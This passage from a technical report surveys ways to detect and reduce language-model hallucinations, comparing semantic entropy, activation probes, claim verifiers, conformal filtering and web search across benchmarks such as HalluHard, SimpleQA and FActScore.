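| Grok 4 | 49 → 51 | 2 → 21 | 22 → 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46 → 47 | 7 → 14 | 14 → 17 |

Each cell gives the score per 100 questions without and with the second answer. When the question stated the rule, the second answer raised every model's score, even with no penalty. Adding one sentence to state the rule also helped on its own, and for Grok and Claude it helped about as much as a second answer. GPT-5 gained much more from the second answer, perhaps because it was overconfident and held back too few answers even when the question stated a penalty.

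Claude's accuracy rose from 37% to 46% when the question included an instruction to make its best guess. It had been declining questions that it could sometimes answer correctly. At stated penalties of three and nine points, all four models scored below zero without the check, although they could have earned zero by abstaining every time. In all cases but one, they abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough to bring their scores up to zero.

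The models ran at their default settings, which may have given some more computing time than others, so the scores are a poor guide to which model is best. The scores are better evidence about the check, because each model is compared with itself.

### Easy questions, every time

SimpleQA's questions are about obscure facts, where answers are likely to vary. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) found that answers also vary on easy tasks. Their Google DeepMind test, *Humanity's First Exam*, has 544 prompts in families of four closely related tasks, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. It measures whether a model succeeds consistently across repeated attempts and across the variants in a family.

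The five best of the 18 models got 96–98% of single attempts right, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across a family. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 92.4%, ahead of its sibling GPT-6.2 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Neon, according to Rojas (2026) in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*. A model that gets 97% of attempts right will get four in a row right only 89% of the time if its failures are independent.

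The same five models scored 100% when at least one success in four attempts was enough for credit. Their failures were therefore mostly inconsistent across attempts, which is the kind of failure that repeated sampling can expose. Extra reasoning time helped much less on images than on text, and 73% of the wrong answers concerned visual perception.

The exam is less informative about factual recall, and it exaggerates how often easy tasks go wrong, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four attempts. They also required the failure to look absurd to an ordinary person.

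### Reading the model's activations

Repeated sampling uses only the model's output, while a probe reads its activations, the numbers the network computes as it produces each word. The simplest probe multiplies each activation by a fixed weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability that the current word is part of an error. Developers set the weights by training the probe on text with labelled errors.

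Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, built probes that flag invented names, dates and citations while the model is still writing. To get labels, they had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web for each name or date in thousands of long answers. In a test with planted errors, this labelling method found 80.6% of them but also marked 15.8% of the unchanged items as false.

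They compared two kinds of probe with semantic entropy. One is a linear probe, which leaves the model unchanged, and the other adds small trainable components to the model's layers. The table gives AUROC for Llama 3.3 70B.

| Test | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with added components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Long medical answers (not in training) | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
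| Short trivia answers | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Maths problems (not in training) | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

These scores still allow many mistakes. If the better probe wrongly flags 10% of real names and dates in long answers, it catches about 70% of the invented ones. In a long answer with 100 names and dates, 20 of them invented, it would flag 14 invented ones and 8 real ones. The probe becomes less useful as the model improves. If only 5 were invented, it would flag 3 or 4 of them and 9 or 10 real ones, so most of its warnings would be false.

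Obeso and colleagues also used the probe to stop Llama mid-answer and replace the response with an abstention. Without this intervention, Llama attempted about 80% of the questions on SimpleQA and got fewer than 30% of those right. Reducing the errors meaningfully also eliminated about half of its right answers, and the researchers conclude that the method is not ready for products. A probe for invented names can also miss a false relationship between real ones, such as a real judge credited with another judge's opinion.

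Farquhar and colleagues had reached the opposite ranking, with semantic entropy ahead of a simple probe that averaged 0.687. Their probe was trained on only 400 examples per question set and read only the final activations, while Obeso and colleagues used about 25,000 examples with labels for individual names and dates. A probe's performance also depends on which words it reads, according to *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024). For one Mistral model on trivia questions, AUROC rose from 0.71 when the probe read the last word of the response to 0.85 when it read the words containing the answer itself.

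Poor transfer between tasks is a bigger problem. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* describes tests of probes on ten sets of tasks, including trivia, maths, common sense and film reviews. A probe trained on one set usually did better than chance on another, but rarely better than a check based on the model's output probabilities, which needs no training. The exceptions were mostly between similar tasks, such as two sets of factual questions. This suggests that a model has several separate signals of correctness, each tied to a skill, rather than a general one that a single probe could learn.

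The results for Llama 70B on medical answers and maths look more encouraging, probably because the training text was longer and more varied. The maths result is weaker than it looks, though, because the linear probe and semantic entropy both scored about 0.85 on maths for the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. On short answers, probes trained on long answers did almost as well as probes trained on short ones. On long answers, probes trained on short answers scored about 0.10 lower than probes trained on long ones. A deployer that buys a probe tested on trivia should not expect the same performance on its own reports.

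No single kind of check has performed best in every setting. In *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026), probes and uncertainty measures outperformed checks that alter the question on a set of school maths problems, while checks against evidence became highly competitive when reference information was available.

### Computing cost and access

The checks differ greatly in how much computation they need. Semantic entropy with ten samples requires ten answers in addition to the one the user sees. It also compares each new answer, in both directions, with one member of each existing group, which takes 18 comparisons if all ten answers agree and 90 if all ten differ. A smaller model can do the comparing, but checking a long answer takes much more work. With 30 claims, two questions per claim and three new answers per question, the model would have to write 180 short answers.

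| Check | Extra work for a short answer | What the company needs |
|---|---|---|
| Output probabilities | Almost none | The probability of each word |
| Two answers | One more answer and one comparison | Text only |
| Semantic entropy | Ten more answers and 18–90 short comparisons | Text only, in the discrete version |
| Linear probe | Almost none, after costly labelling and training | The model's activations |
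| Probe on a second model | The second model reads the answer | Text, and the second model's activations |

The two-answer check somewhat more than doubles the cost of an answer. The experiment's documentation, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper Evaluating large language models for accuracy*, breaks down the total cost of $2,778.56 by model, though it lists GPT-5.2 where the paper has GPT-5. Without grading, each pair of answers and their comparison cost about 3 cents on average, ranging from less than 1 cent for Claude to more than 4 cents for Grok. That is little for a legal question but a lot for a free service with a billion users. Most of the expense came from the reasoning the models do before they answer, so resampling checks cost most on the models that reason longest.

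A linear probe runs while the model writes, so it adds almost no overhead and can stop an invented name before the user sees it. It requires access to the model's activations, which usually only the developer has. A deployer using a closed model can ask it the same question twice and compare the answers, or feed the text to an open model and probe that instead. The second option looks feasible, because when Obeso and colleagues tested probes on text from other models, AUROC typically changed by only 0.02 to 0.04.

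### Errors that stay the same

All these checks are weak against a model that is consistently wrong. If the training text repeatedly gave the heating value of coke as 28.4 instead of 24.8, the model might answer 28.4 ten times out of ten. The semantic entropy would be zero, and more samples would not change it. Farquhar and colleagues state that their method detects confabulations, not errors that a model learned from its training data. Training a model to check its own drafts, as Altinisik and colleagues did, has the same weakness.

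In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared how well several checks detect self-consistent errors and other errors. They called an error self-consistent if the model's main answer was wrong and 15 further samples all had the same meaning as that answer. The tests covered four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using science and trivia questions. Each test mixed right answers with errors of only one type. The table gives the range of AUROC scores.

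| Check | Errors that vary | Errors that stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Output probabilities | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe, same question set as in training | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Probe, different question set | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |

Semantic entropy drops from one of the best checks to about chance. It sometimes does worse than chance, because a stable error always looks certain while some correct answers vary. Probes keep more of their accuracy, so activations must carry some information that repeated answers do not. Their scores usually fall further when the questions also differ from those in training, but stay well above chance.

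Tan and colleagues counted self-consistent errors and errors that varied between answers in Qwen models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and Llama models with 1 to 70 billion. As the models grew, the varying errors became much less common, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. The errors that remain in a large model are therefore harder to catch by asking again.

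The two-answer experiment gives a rough idea of how common stable errors are in more recent models. About a third of the wrong answers from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4 passed the check, as did about two thirds of those from Claude Opus 4.5. Claude had already declined to answer a third of the questions, possibly including many on which its answers would have varied. These shares overstate how many errors are fully stable, because two answers can agree by chance. If a model gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time, that answer has a 60% chance of matching one more sample but only about a 1 in 2,000 chance of matching all of 15 more. The models may also have marked some conflicting answers as consistent.

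Models can give wrong answers with high certainty even to questions they are able to answer correctly. *HACK* (2025) reports that 9–43% of wrong answers to such questions had high certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) reports a similar range, 10–40%, but adds little independent support because the two papers use nearly the same method. In both, right answers had higher certainty than wrong ones on average, but many right answers had low certainty. A stricter certainty cut-off would therefore withhold more right answers and still let the most confident errors through.

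Tan and colleagues gave a second model the first model's answer, trained a probe on the second model's activations and combined its score with that of the first model's probe. On self-consistent errors, with training and test questions from the same dataset, this raised AUROC from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93. The gain depends on the second model not making the same mistakes as the first.

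## External verifiers that check claims against evidence

An external verifier compares a finished answer with evidence, so it can catch errors that the model makes consistently and that repeated sampling therefore misses. This works only if the right evidence exists and the verifier finds it and reads it correctly. Developers also use verifiers to compute training rewards, but here they use the verdict to decide what to do with the answer itself.

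### From an answer to a set of verdicts

Most verifiers split the answer into individual claims, look for evidence on each, judge whether the evidence supports the claim, and block, correct or flag the claims that fail.

Splitting a sentence into separate claims helps because a sentence can be partly true. *MiniCheck* (2024), a paper on small checking models, gives an example from the summary of an interview. According to the summary, some airlines consider weather and labor problems beyond their control, but experts disagree. That makes four claims, two about the airlines and two about the experts. In the interview, the expert accepted that airlines cannot control the weather, so the claim that experts disagree about the weather is unsupported.

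A badly split claim is hard to check. For example, "He won it in 2010" doesn't tell a search program which person or prize to look for. *LLMpedia* (2026), a system for writing and checking encyclopedia articles, requires every claim to name its subject and state only one thing. The splitting instructions in *EvoTrustRAG* (2026) also require keeping dates, quantities and negations.

The wording of a search query can bias the evidence it finds. *RARR* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a passage stating that California produces the most peaches. Searching for that sentence found an article that repeated the claim, while the neutral question "Which state produces the most peaches?" found a newer article that named South Carolina. The second search revealed a conflict between sources but did not settle which was right. *JointCQ* (2025) reports that the early steps of writing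 claims and queries limited its system's accuracy more than the final judgment did.

Many systems label each claim as supported, contradicted, or not enough information. Others merge the last two labels into "unsupported". The distinction matters because a verifier can correct a contradicted claim from the evidence, but it can only delete, soften or mark a claim for which it found nothing.

### From RARR and FActScore to small checkers

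RARR, an early system for correcting answers, writes questions about a passage, searches the web for each one and keeps the most relevant extract. If a model finds that the extract and the passage disagree, RARR edits the passage as little as possible. In one case it changed the named writer of a song from Henry Roth to Jules Shear.

Gao and colleagues tested RARR on answers that Google's PaLM model wrote to real search questions. RARR's edits raised the share of sentences fully supported by the evidence from 35.4% to 43.4%, and 90% of the edited passages kept their original intent. An older editing system reached 48.3%, but only 16% of its passages kept their intent, often because it cut several sentences down to one. RARR left more than half of the sentences without full support, partly because it tends to keep a claim when it finds no evidence.

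In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) used claim checking to measure the factual accuracy of long answers. A model's FActScore is the average share of an answer's claims that a chosen source supports, excluding questions the model declines. They asked three systems for biographies of 183 people and had freelancers check every claim against Wikipedia. ChatGPT scored 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which searched the web, scored 71.5%. In ChatGPT's biographies, 40% of sentences mixed supported and unsupported claims.

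The measure rests on three assumptions: nobody would dispute whether the source supports a claim, every claim matters equally, and the source does not contradict itself. The second is the least realistic for most products, since a wrong drug dose matters more than a wrong middle name.

Checking by hand cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic version, which estimated a model's overall score with an error below 2%. The individual verdicts may be less accurate than that figure suggests, because wrong verdicts in opposite directions cancel out in the overall score. A deployer that uses the verdicts to delete claims needs each verdict to be right.

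SAFE, a checker from 2024, looks for evidence on Google instead of Wikipedia. It does five rounds of searching for each claim, then has a model judge the claim from the short extracts in the search results.

Checking claims this way takes a lot of computation. The biographies in the FActScore study averaged 26 to 41 claims, so comparing each claim with five documents takes 130 to 205 checks per biography. MiniCheck, a model with 770 million parameters, does only this comparison. GPT-4 made its training examples by writing documents in which a claim followed only from two sentences together, then rewriting them without one of the two. The model therefore had to learn to combine sentences and to notice when one was missing.

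MiniCheck averaged 74.7% balanced accuracy on ten sets of human-labelled claims, compared with 75.3% for GPT-4. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on supported and unsupported claims, so guessing scores 50%. Checking all 13,000 test claims cost $0.24 with MiniCheck and $107 with GPT-4.

Splitting sentences into smaller claims before the comparison barely changed GPT-4's score and lowered MiniCheck's by 1.4 points, while multiplying the cost by two to four. Splitting can still help a search program find the right documents. Longer texts do need dividing. In *Hallucination Detection and Evaluation of Large Language Model*, Zhang, Wang and Meng (2025) found that HHEM, another small checker, caught 67% of false short answers but only 32% of summaries with errors, because it gave each summary one score and the correct sentences outweighed the false one. When the summaries were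 divided and matched with the relevant source text, HHEM caught about 54% of those with errors, but the share of correct summaries it wrongly flagged also rose, from 21% to 31%.

### A judge that opens the sources

Some newer systems read whole documents. LLMpedia fetches the full Wikipedia article on a subject. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) uses a verifier, called a judge, to grade long answers about court cases, research papers and medical guidelines. It requires models to cite a source for each factual claim, so the judge can look for both reference failures, where the cited source doesn't exist, and content-grounding failures, where the source doesn't support the claim.

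The judge works in four stages. First, a model extracts the claims that carry a citation. A planning model then writes a search query, receives five results, and typically selects at most two web pages and one PDF to open. It repeats this up to five times, stopping once it rates the evidence sufficient. Next, a program divides the retrieved text into blocks and keeps those closest in meaning to the claim, up to about 1,500 words. Finally, GPT-5-mini gives one verdict on whether the source exists as cited and another on whether it supports the claim. If GPT-5-mini does not reach a verdict, a model with its own search tool takes over.

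Search extracts are often too short to show whether a source supports a claim. One claim in the test concerned a review article on leptoquarks, a type of hypothetical particle, and their effect on a rare decay. The extracts showed only that the article was about leptoquarks, so SAFE judged the claim unsupported. The HalluHard judge opened the article and found the supporting passage. A checker that reads only extracts can also miss an error. One model wrote that the SimpleQA test covers "time-sensitive knowledge" and cited the right paper with the right details, but the paper requires answers that do not change over time.

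To test the judge, two postgraduates labelled claims from ten answers about research papers.

| Comparison | Agreement on whether the source exists as cited | Agreement on whether it supports the claim |
|---|---|---|
| One annotator with the other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| HalluHard judge with the annotators | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| OpenAI model with web search, with the annotators | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| SAFE with the annotators | 94.0% | 81.8% |

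The sample is small. Ten answers yielded just over 120 claims, and the percentages in the last column are consistent with a set of 99 claims on which the annotators agreed. If so, the judge matched the annotators on 87 claims and SAFE matched them on 81, and the comparison would leave out the claims that divided the annotators, which were probably the hardest. Missing context explained only half of the cases that the judge got right and SAFE got wrong. The other half depended on how strictly each system compared the claim's wording with the source's.

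In a separate check of 100 legal claims, a human reviewer agreed with the judge's verdict on the source 94% of the time and on its content 86% of the time. The reviewer could see the judge's verdicts, which may have raised agreement. Some of the judge's errors came from being too strict. For example, it rejected a real article because the citation gave the pages as 637–644 instead of 637–645.

The judge took about as long as the OpenAI model with web search and cost about a third as much. Its searches for all ten answers cost $0.11, and the rest went to GPT-5-mini. The annotators took around ten hours for the same answers, or about five minutes per claim.

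### How false alarms come to dominate

An agreement rate does not show how many of a verifier's mistakes are missed errors and how many are false alarms. Suppose 10 of 100 claims are false, and a verifier catches 85% of the false claims and wrongly flags 10% of the true ones. It flags 8.5 false claims and 9 true ones, so about half of its flags are wrong. Of the 82.5 claims that pass, 1.5 are false, or 1.8%.

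As with the probes for invented names, a larger share of the flags is wrong when the model makes fewer errors:

| False claims per 100 | False claims flagged | True claims flagged | Share of flags that are wrong | Error rate of what passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 25.5 | 7 | 22% | 6.7% |
| 10 | 8.5 | 9 | 51% | 1.8% |
| 1 | 0.85 | 9.9 | 92% | 0.2% |

The top row is close to conditions in HalluHard, where the best model with search hallucinated in about 30% of claims. In the bottom row, half the flags would be right only if the verifier wrongly flagged about 0.9% of true claims or fewer. A verifier that works well on a hard benchmark can therefore wrongly flag too many true claims in a product that is usually right.

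Whether to delete flagged claims depends on how harmful an error is. If deleting a true claim loses one point and deleting a false one saves L points, deletion is worthwhile in the middle row when L exceeds 9/8.5, or about 1.1, and in the bottom row when L exceeds 9.9/0.85, or about 11.6. A warning or a second check carries a smaller penalty than deletion, so it can be worthwhile at a lower L.

Blocking a whole answer because of one flag is rarely practical. If a verifier has an independent 10% chance of wrongly flagging each true claim, an answer with 30 true claims and no false ones has only a 4% chance of passing.

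Current small checkers are less accurate than these figures assume. MiniCheck and GPT-4 averaged about 75% balanced accuracy. If they did equally well on true and false claims, they would catch 7.5 of the 10 false claims and wrongly flag 22.5 of the 90 true ones, so three quarters of their flags would be wrong.

In *HalluPeer*, Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) studied a real case in which errors were rare. They read 1,161 reviews of papers submitted to a machine-learning conference and found 20 errors about what the papers contained. Their best detector caught all 20, but its false-alarm rate was 22.1%. If each error was in a different review, the detector also flagged about 252 sound reviews, or nearly 13 for each error. Reading the roughly 272 flagged reviews would still be much less work for an editor than reading all 1,161, but a system that automatically rejected every flagged review would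 do far more harm than good.

### Removing claims until a chosen error level is met

The arithmetic above assumes the verifier's cut-off is already set. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) shows how to set it to limit the share of answers that still contain a false claim after filtering. If the permitted error level α is 20%, at least 80% of filtered answers should contain no false claim.

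The method needs a score for each claim and a set of calibration answers whose claims people have marked true or false. For each calibration answer, a program finds the lowest cut-off at which all the remaining claims are true. If a false claim has a high score, the cut-off has to be higher still. The program sorts these cut-offs and picks the one at position

⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where n is the number of calibration answers and the brackets mean rounding up. With 50 answers and α at 20%, that is the 41st lowest. For every new answer, the system then deletes the claims that score below this value.

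The guarantee follows from an argument about ranks. Each answer has a lowest safe cut-off, which is unknown for a new answer. If the new question is like the 50 calibration questions, the new answer's lowest safe cut-off is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it falls in the lowest 41, where the chosen cut-off is high enough, is 41/51, or 80.4%. With 50 calibration answers, no guarantee can exceed 50/51, or about 98%, unless the system deletes everything.

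Mohri and Hashimoto applied the method to GPT-4. On biographies, fewer than a third of the original answers were free of false claims, and raising that share to 80% meant deleting about half of the claims. On questions from Google users, deleting about a quarter of the claims raised the share of fully correct answers by about 15 percentage points. In a biography of the journalist Michael Valpy, the filter removed his birth date and a claim about award nominations but kept the claims about his newspaper career and books.

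Their best scores came from counting how often a claim recurred in five more answers from GPT-4, without consulting any documents. The method works with any score, including a verifier's, but if the score is poor, it has to delete more true claims. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) scores a claim by multiplying a document's similarity to the question by its similarity to the claim. A claim with the wrong year would probably score almost as high as the correct one, because the two sentences are alike.

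The guarantee requires the calibration and new questions to be exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information, as if all were drawn at random from one pool. Even then, it applies only on average, so the share of correct answers may be below 80% for questions about a particular topic, such as medicine. An unlucky calibration sample can also set the cut-off too low. When Mohri and Hashimoto calibrated on random halves of their 50 answers, the share of correct answers varied with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points.

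Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, tested what happens when the assumption fails. When they set the cut-off with claims from GPT-4 and applied it to answers from a smaller open model, the share of fully correct answers could fall below the target, most clearly on maths problems. The share also fell sharply when they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones. Adding the same proportion of false claims to the calibration set restored the target, but many more answers came out empty, and empty answers count as correct under the guarantee because they contain no false claims.

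A deployer therefore needs new labels when its model or its users' questions change. Scoring, however, can take little computation. In the same tests, a small model trained to judge whether one text implies another matched or outperformed much larger language models using less than a hundredth of the computation.

### Rules written in formal logic

Conformal filtering gives a statistical guarantee about a group of answers. For some questions a program can prove that an individual answer follows from a set of rules. An employer might give full-time staff 20 days of leave after 12 months' service and 10 days before that. A developer can write the policy as

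full-time and months ≥ 12 → leave = 20
full-time and months < 12 → leave = 10

Suppose an assistant tells a full-time employee with eight months' service that they have 20 days of leave. A model translates the answer into the same notation (full-time, months = 8, leave = 20), and a logic solver finds that the answer contradicts the second rule. If the policy did not mention part-time staff, the solver would report that an answer about a part-time employee neither follows from the rules nor conflicts with them. The solver gives the same verdict every time and can show which rule the answer broke.

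This approach suits eligibility rules, price lists and similar policies that an organisation writes itself. It cannot establish when a bridge opened, because no set of rules implies the date. The solver also works only from the model's translation of the text, so if the model translates "eight months" as 18, the solver will prove a statement that differs from the original. Policies that depend on words like "reasonable" cannot be translated exactly.

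The translation therefore needs its own check. *SCP-NL2TL* (2026) describes a system for translating ordinary instructions into temporal logic, which expresses what must happen before, after or until something else. The system abstains when the evidence for a translation is weak. It also sets aside instructions that look unlike its calibration examples, although no such filter can detect every unfamiliar instruction.

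### Missing evidence, wrong evidence and lost context

A web search cannot confirm a true statement that nobody has published, and a verifier may be unable to tell whether the evidence doesn't exist or the search missed it. In *Towards Unification of Hallucination Detection and Fact Verification for Large Language Models* (2025), a verifier marked a true statement about the performer Taylor Momsen as a hallucination because its search found no passage about her. Min and colleagues examined 30 of PerplexityAI's claims that annotators had marked as unsupported by Wikipedia. A sentence in Wikipedia directly contradicted 13 of them. Another seven could be judged unsupported only by reading the whole page, often because it left out something it should have mentioned if true. Five were subjective, and three were annotators' mistakes.

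A verifier that uses wrong or irrelevant evidence can turn a true claim into a false one. One passage correctly stated that the television series *In the Heat of the Night* aired on NBC from 1988, but RARR found a page inviting people to watch it on MeTV, a channel that shows reruns, and changed NBC to MeTV. In another case, RARR correctly changed the number of fingers on each of Homer Simpson's hands from five to four, but left the conclusion that he needs only one hand to count to five, which no longer followed. Gao and colleagues avoid the term "fact-checking" for their system because support from a source does not make a claim true.

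Claims can also change meaning when a program takes them out of the answer. "Start at half the usual dose" may be right for the patient in the question and wrong for most others. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), which tests clinical answers against guidelines, has its judge use the question to identify whom a claim is about, but never as evidence. In code, a function may look invented if the judge can't see that the answer defined it a few lines earlier. Fan and colleagues therefore give their judge the whole response when it checks code. Lin, Yao and colleagues found false alarms in reviews that quoted an exaggerated claim from the paper under review, because the detector treated the claim as the reviewer's own.

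### Verifiers outside the field they were built for

A checker's average score can hide large differences between subjects. Across ten datasets, MiniCheck's balanced accuracy ranged from 59% on expert-written questions to 86%. GPT-4's ranged from 59% to 88%, so the hardest claims were not just a problem for small models. In *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Chundru and Biswas (2026) trained a detector that had an F1 score of 0.915 on a general test but 0.52 on biomedical claims. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of errors caught with the share of flags that are right.

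Lin, Yao and colleagues made a harder test by having a model insert errors into human-written reviews of research papers. The verifier had to compare each review with the paper and separate factual mistakes from legitimate criticism. The table shows the share of correct verdicts.

| Verifier | Whole reviews | Single sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Four existing checkers, including HHEM | 51–52% | 49–64% |
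| GPT-5.2 with instructions | 58% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, fine-tuned on reviews | 84% | 85% |
| Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned on reviews | 90% | 94% |

The existing checkers performed close to chance on whole reviews. Even their best result on sentences was poor. The published scores imply that only about a third of the sentences contained a planted error, so a program that flagged nothing would have been right about 66% of the time.

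Fine-tuning on the right kind of text mattered more than size here, since a fine-tuned model with 3 billion parameters beat GPT-5.2 on both tasks. The fine-tuned models' scores barely changed when a different model planted the errors, which suggests they hadn't just learned to recognise the style of the planted errors. They also transferred between two conferences, NeurIPS and ICLR. Both conferences cover machine learning, however, and Lin, Yao and colleagues warn that the detectors may need adapting for reviews in other sciences.

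## The same models tested with and without each layer

The most direct way to measure what a layer contributes is to run the same model on the same questions with and without it. The result depends on the questions, so a deployer also needs to know whether the gain carries over to its own questions. If search halves a model's errors on short medical questions, it may do less on a new subject, such as law, or a new kind of question, such as a doctor's request for a page of advice with citations. If a guideline changed last month, the right answer also depends on a fact newer than the training data.

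Abstention training partly carried over to new question sets, and probes of a model's activations were often less accurate on unfamiliar tasks. For search, HalluHard, the benchmark whose judge opens the sources a model cites, has the most detailed comparison across subjects.

### Search on and off in four subjects

HalluHard has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. Fan and colleagues took 200 of the legal questions from the set that Magesh and colleagues had used to test commercial legal tools, and a model wrote the other 50 from past bar exams. Models also wrote the research questions from paper abstracts. Half of those papers had 5 to 30 citations and half had more than 1,000. A typical coding question asks for five libraries in the language Scala that do a particular job.

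Each conversation has three turns. After the tested model answers, a second model plays the user and asks a follow-up question. Every question includes an instruction to cite sources. For each of law, research and medicine, Fan and colleagues scored 100 conversations and sampled five claims from each answer, for up to 1,500 claims per subject. A claim counts as a hallucination if its source does not exist as cited or does not support it. In coding, they scored all 600 answers and failed any that contained an invented package, import, function or argument.

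| Subject | GPT-5.2-thinking, no search | GPT-5.2-thinking, search | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Coding (share of answers) | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

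Search halved Opus's average hallucination rate. Opus hallucinated more than GPT-5.2-thinking without search but less when both models used it. But more than 90% of Opus's improvement came from research and medicine, so a law firm or software company that relied on the average would expect too much from search.

The two increases in the table, on legal cases for GPT-5.2-thinking and on coding for Opus, are probably too small to mean anything. Even if each claim and each answer were independent, chance would produce differences of this size in roughly one in four or five comparisons, and claims from the same conversation are not independent. Most of the increase for Opus came from one programming language, Elixir, where its rate rose from 23.3% to 32.0% of 150 answers. Another model, GLM-4.7, had rates between 64.6% and 69.4% on legal cases when Fan and colleagues changed only its temperature,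 the setting that controls randomness. It is safer to conclude that search made little difference in these two cases. That is still a poor result, since many companies treat search as the standard remedy.

On legal cases, more reasoning helped GPT-5.2 more than search did. Without search, its error rate was 46.4% with reasoning off, 33.5% at the default effort and 25.7% at high effort, which is about 10 points below its rate with search at the default effort. Opus's rate barely changed with effort, staying between 44.7% and 46.2% at all three settings. The most effective layer can therefore differ between models even on the same subject.

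### Real sources that do not support the claim

Search removed most reference failures but was less effective against content-grounding failures. Fan and colleagues report the two separately for the research questions:

| Model | Reference failures | Content-grounding failures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking, no search | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking, search | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 38.6% | 83.9% |
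| Claude Opus 4.5, search | 7.0% | 29.5% |

With search, 52.6% of GPT-5.2-thinking's research claims failed the reference check, the content check or both, and 51.6% failed the content check. Perfect references would therefore have lowered its hallucination rate by only about one percentage point, and Opus's by about a tenth of a point. A product that checks only whether its citations exist would miss nearly all of these errors.

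Part of the problem was that many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, and the models could not open PDF files from the links they found, although the judge could. A model might see a title and an abstract, then fill in the method from memory. Claude cited encyclopedic pages much more often than GPT, which more often cited research papers, and Fan and colleagues think this explains much of the difference in content-grounding failures. If so, Claude did better partly because it chose pages it could read, and a tool that opened PDFs might reduce the difference.

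These results seem to conflict with *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026), a Stanford study of how quickly findings about language models go out of date. In 2023, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, to write short literature reviews, and 55% of the works it cited were fake. When Queen and Zou repeated that test on current systems, GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 seldom invented a citation, though some other models still did.

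Queen and Zou retested 50 published findings, including one about fake citations, on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They fitted a trend to each effect and called a finding expired if a fifth or less of the original effect remained in September 2026. By that standard, 22 findings had expired, including the one about fake citations, while 17 had weakened, 8 had persisted and 3 had grown stronger. If the effect is simply the share of citations that are fake, models could still invent up to 11% of their citations and the finding would count as expired.

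The two studies mostly measure different errors. Queen and Zou test whether a cited work exists. HalluHard's reference failures with search were also fairly rare, at 6–7%, a figure that includes real works cited with a wrong detail, because its judge can fail an article over one wrong page number. Most of HalluHard's hallucinations are claims that a real source does not support, which a count of fake citations would miss.

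HalluHard's models did have high reference failure rates without search, 28.1% and 38.6%. Those models date from late 2025, half of the research questions came from obscure papers, and the judge was strict, and any of these could explain the difference. Queen and Zou also listed hallucinations in niche fields and invented software packages as findings that had only weakened. That fits HalluHard, where the models did worst on specialised material.

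### Short questions, long answers and conversations

How much a layer reduces a model's errors can depend on the kind of question. In 2025, OpenAI tested GPT-5-thinking on two sets of requests from LongFact, a benchmark that asks for long answers about concepts and about particular things, and on the biographies from FActScore. With browsing disabled, OpenAI reported hallucination rates of 1.1% for concepts, 1.4% for particular things and 3.7% for biographies. With browsing enabled, the rates were 0.7%, 0.8% and 1.0%. Search removed about 40% of the errors on LongFact and nearly three quarters of those on biographies, where the model made more errors without it.

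In OpenAI's later figures for GPT-5.2 Thinking on real ChatGPT queries, search roughly halved the share of answers with an error, from 12.0% to 6.1%. Search reduced Opus's error rate on HalluHard by about the same proportion, although Opus's error rates were far higher.

GPT-5-thinking, the same model OpenAI had tested, hallucinated in 64.8% of cases on HalluHard without search, averaged over the four subjects. HalluHard covers details that few web pages contain, whereas LongFact and FActScore deal mainly with topics that the web covers well. The instruction to cite sources also raises the rate. If the engineer's assistant correctly gives the heating value of coke as 24.8 but cites a handbook that does not exist, HalluHard counts the claim as a hallucination, while a test of truth alone would count it as correct.

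Search gives a model a page to cite along with the fact, so the difference between HalluHard's results with and without search reflects both better facts and better citations. It probably overstates how much search improves factual accuracy. The combined figure may still be more useful to lawyers and researchers, who have to be able to check the source.

Errors are even rarer on short questions with single answers. According to Fan and colleagues, GPT-5-thinking with web search gets 95.1% of SimpleQA right, and an estimated 3% of that test's own answers are wrong, so the score can hardly rise further. The newer GPT-5.2-thinking, also with search, had an average hallucination rate of 38.2% on HalluHard. A supplier could quote the SimpleQA score accurately and still mislead a customer whose work resembles HalluHard.

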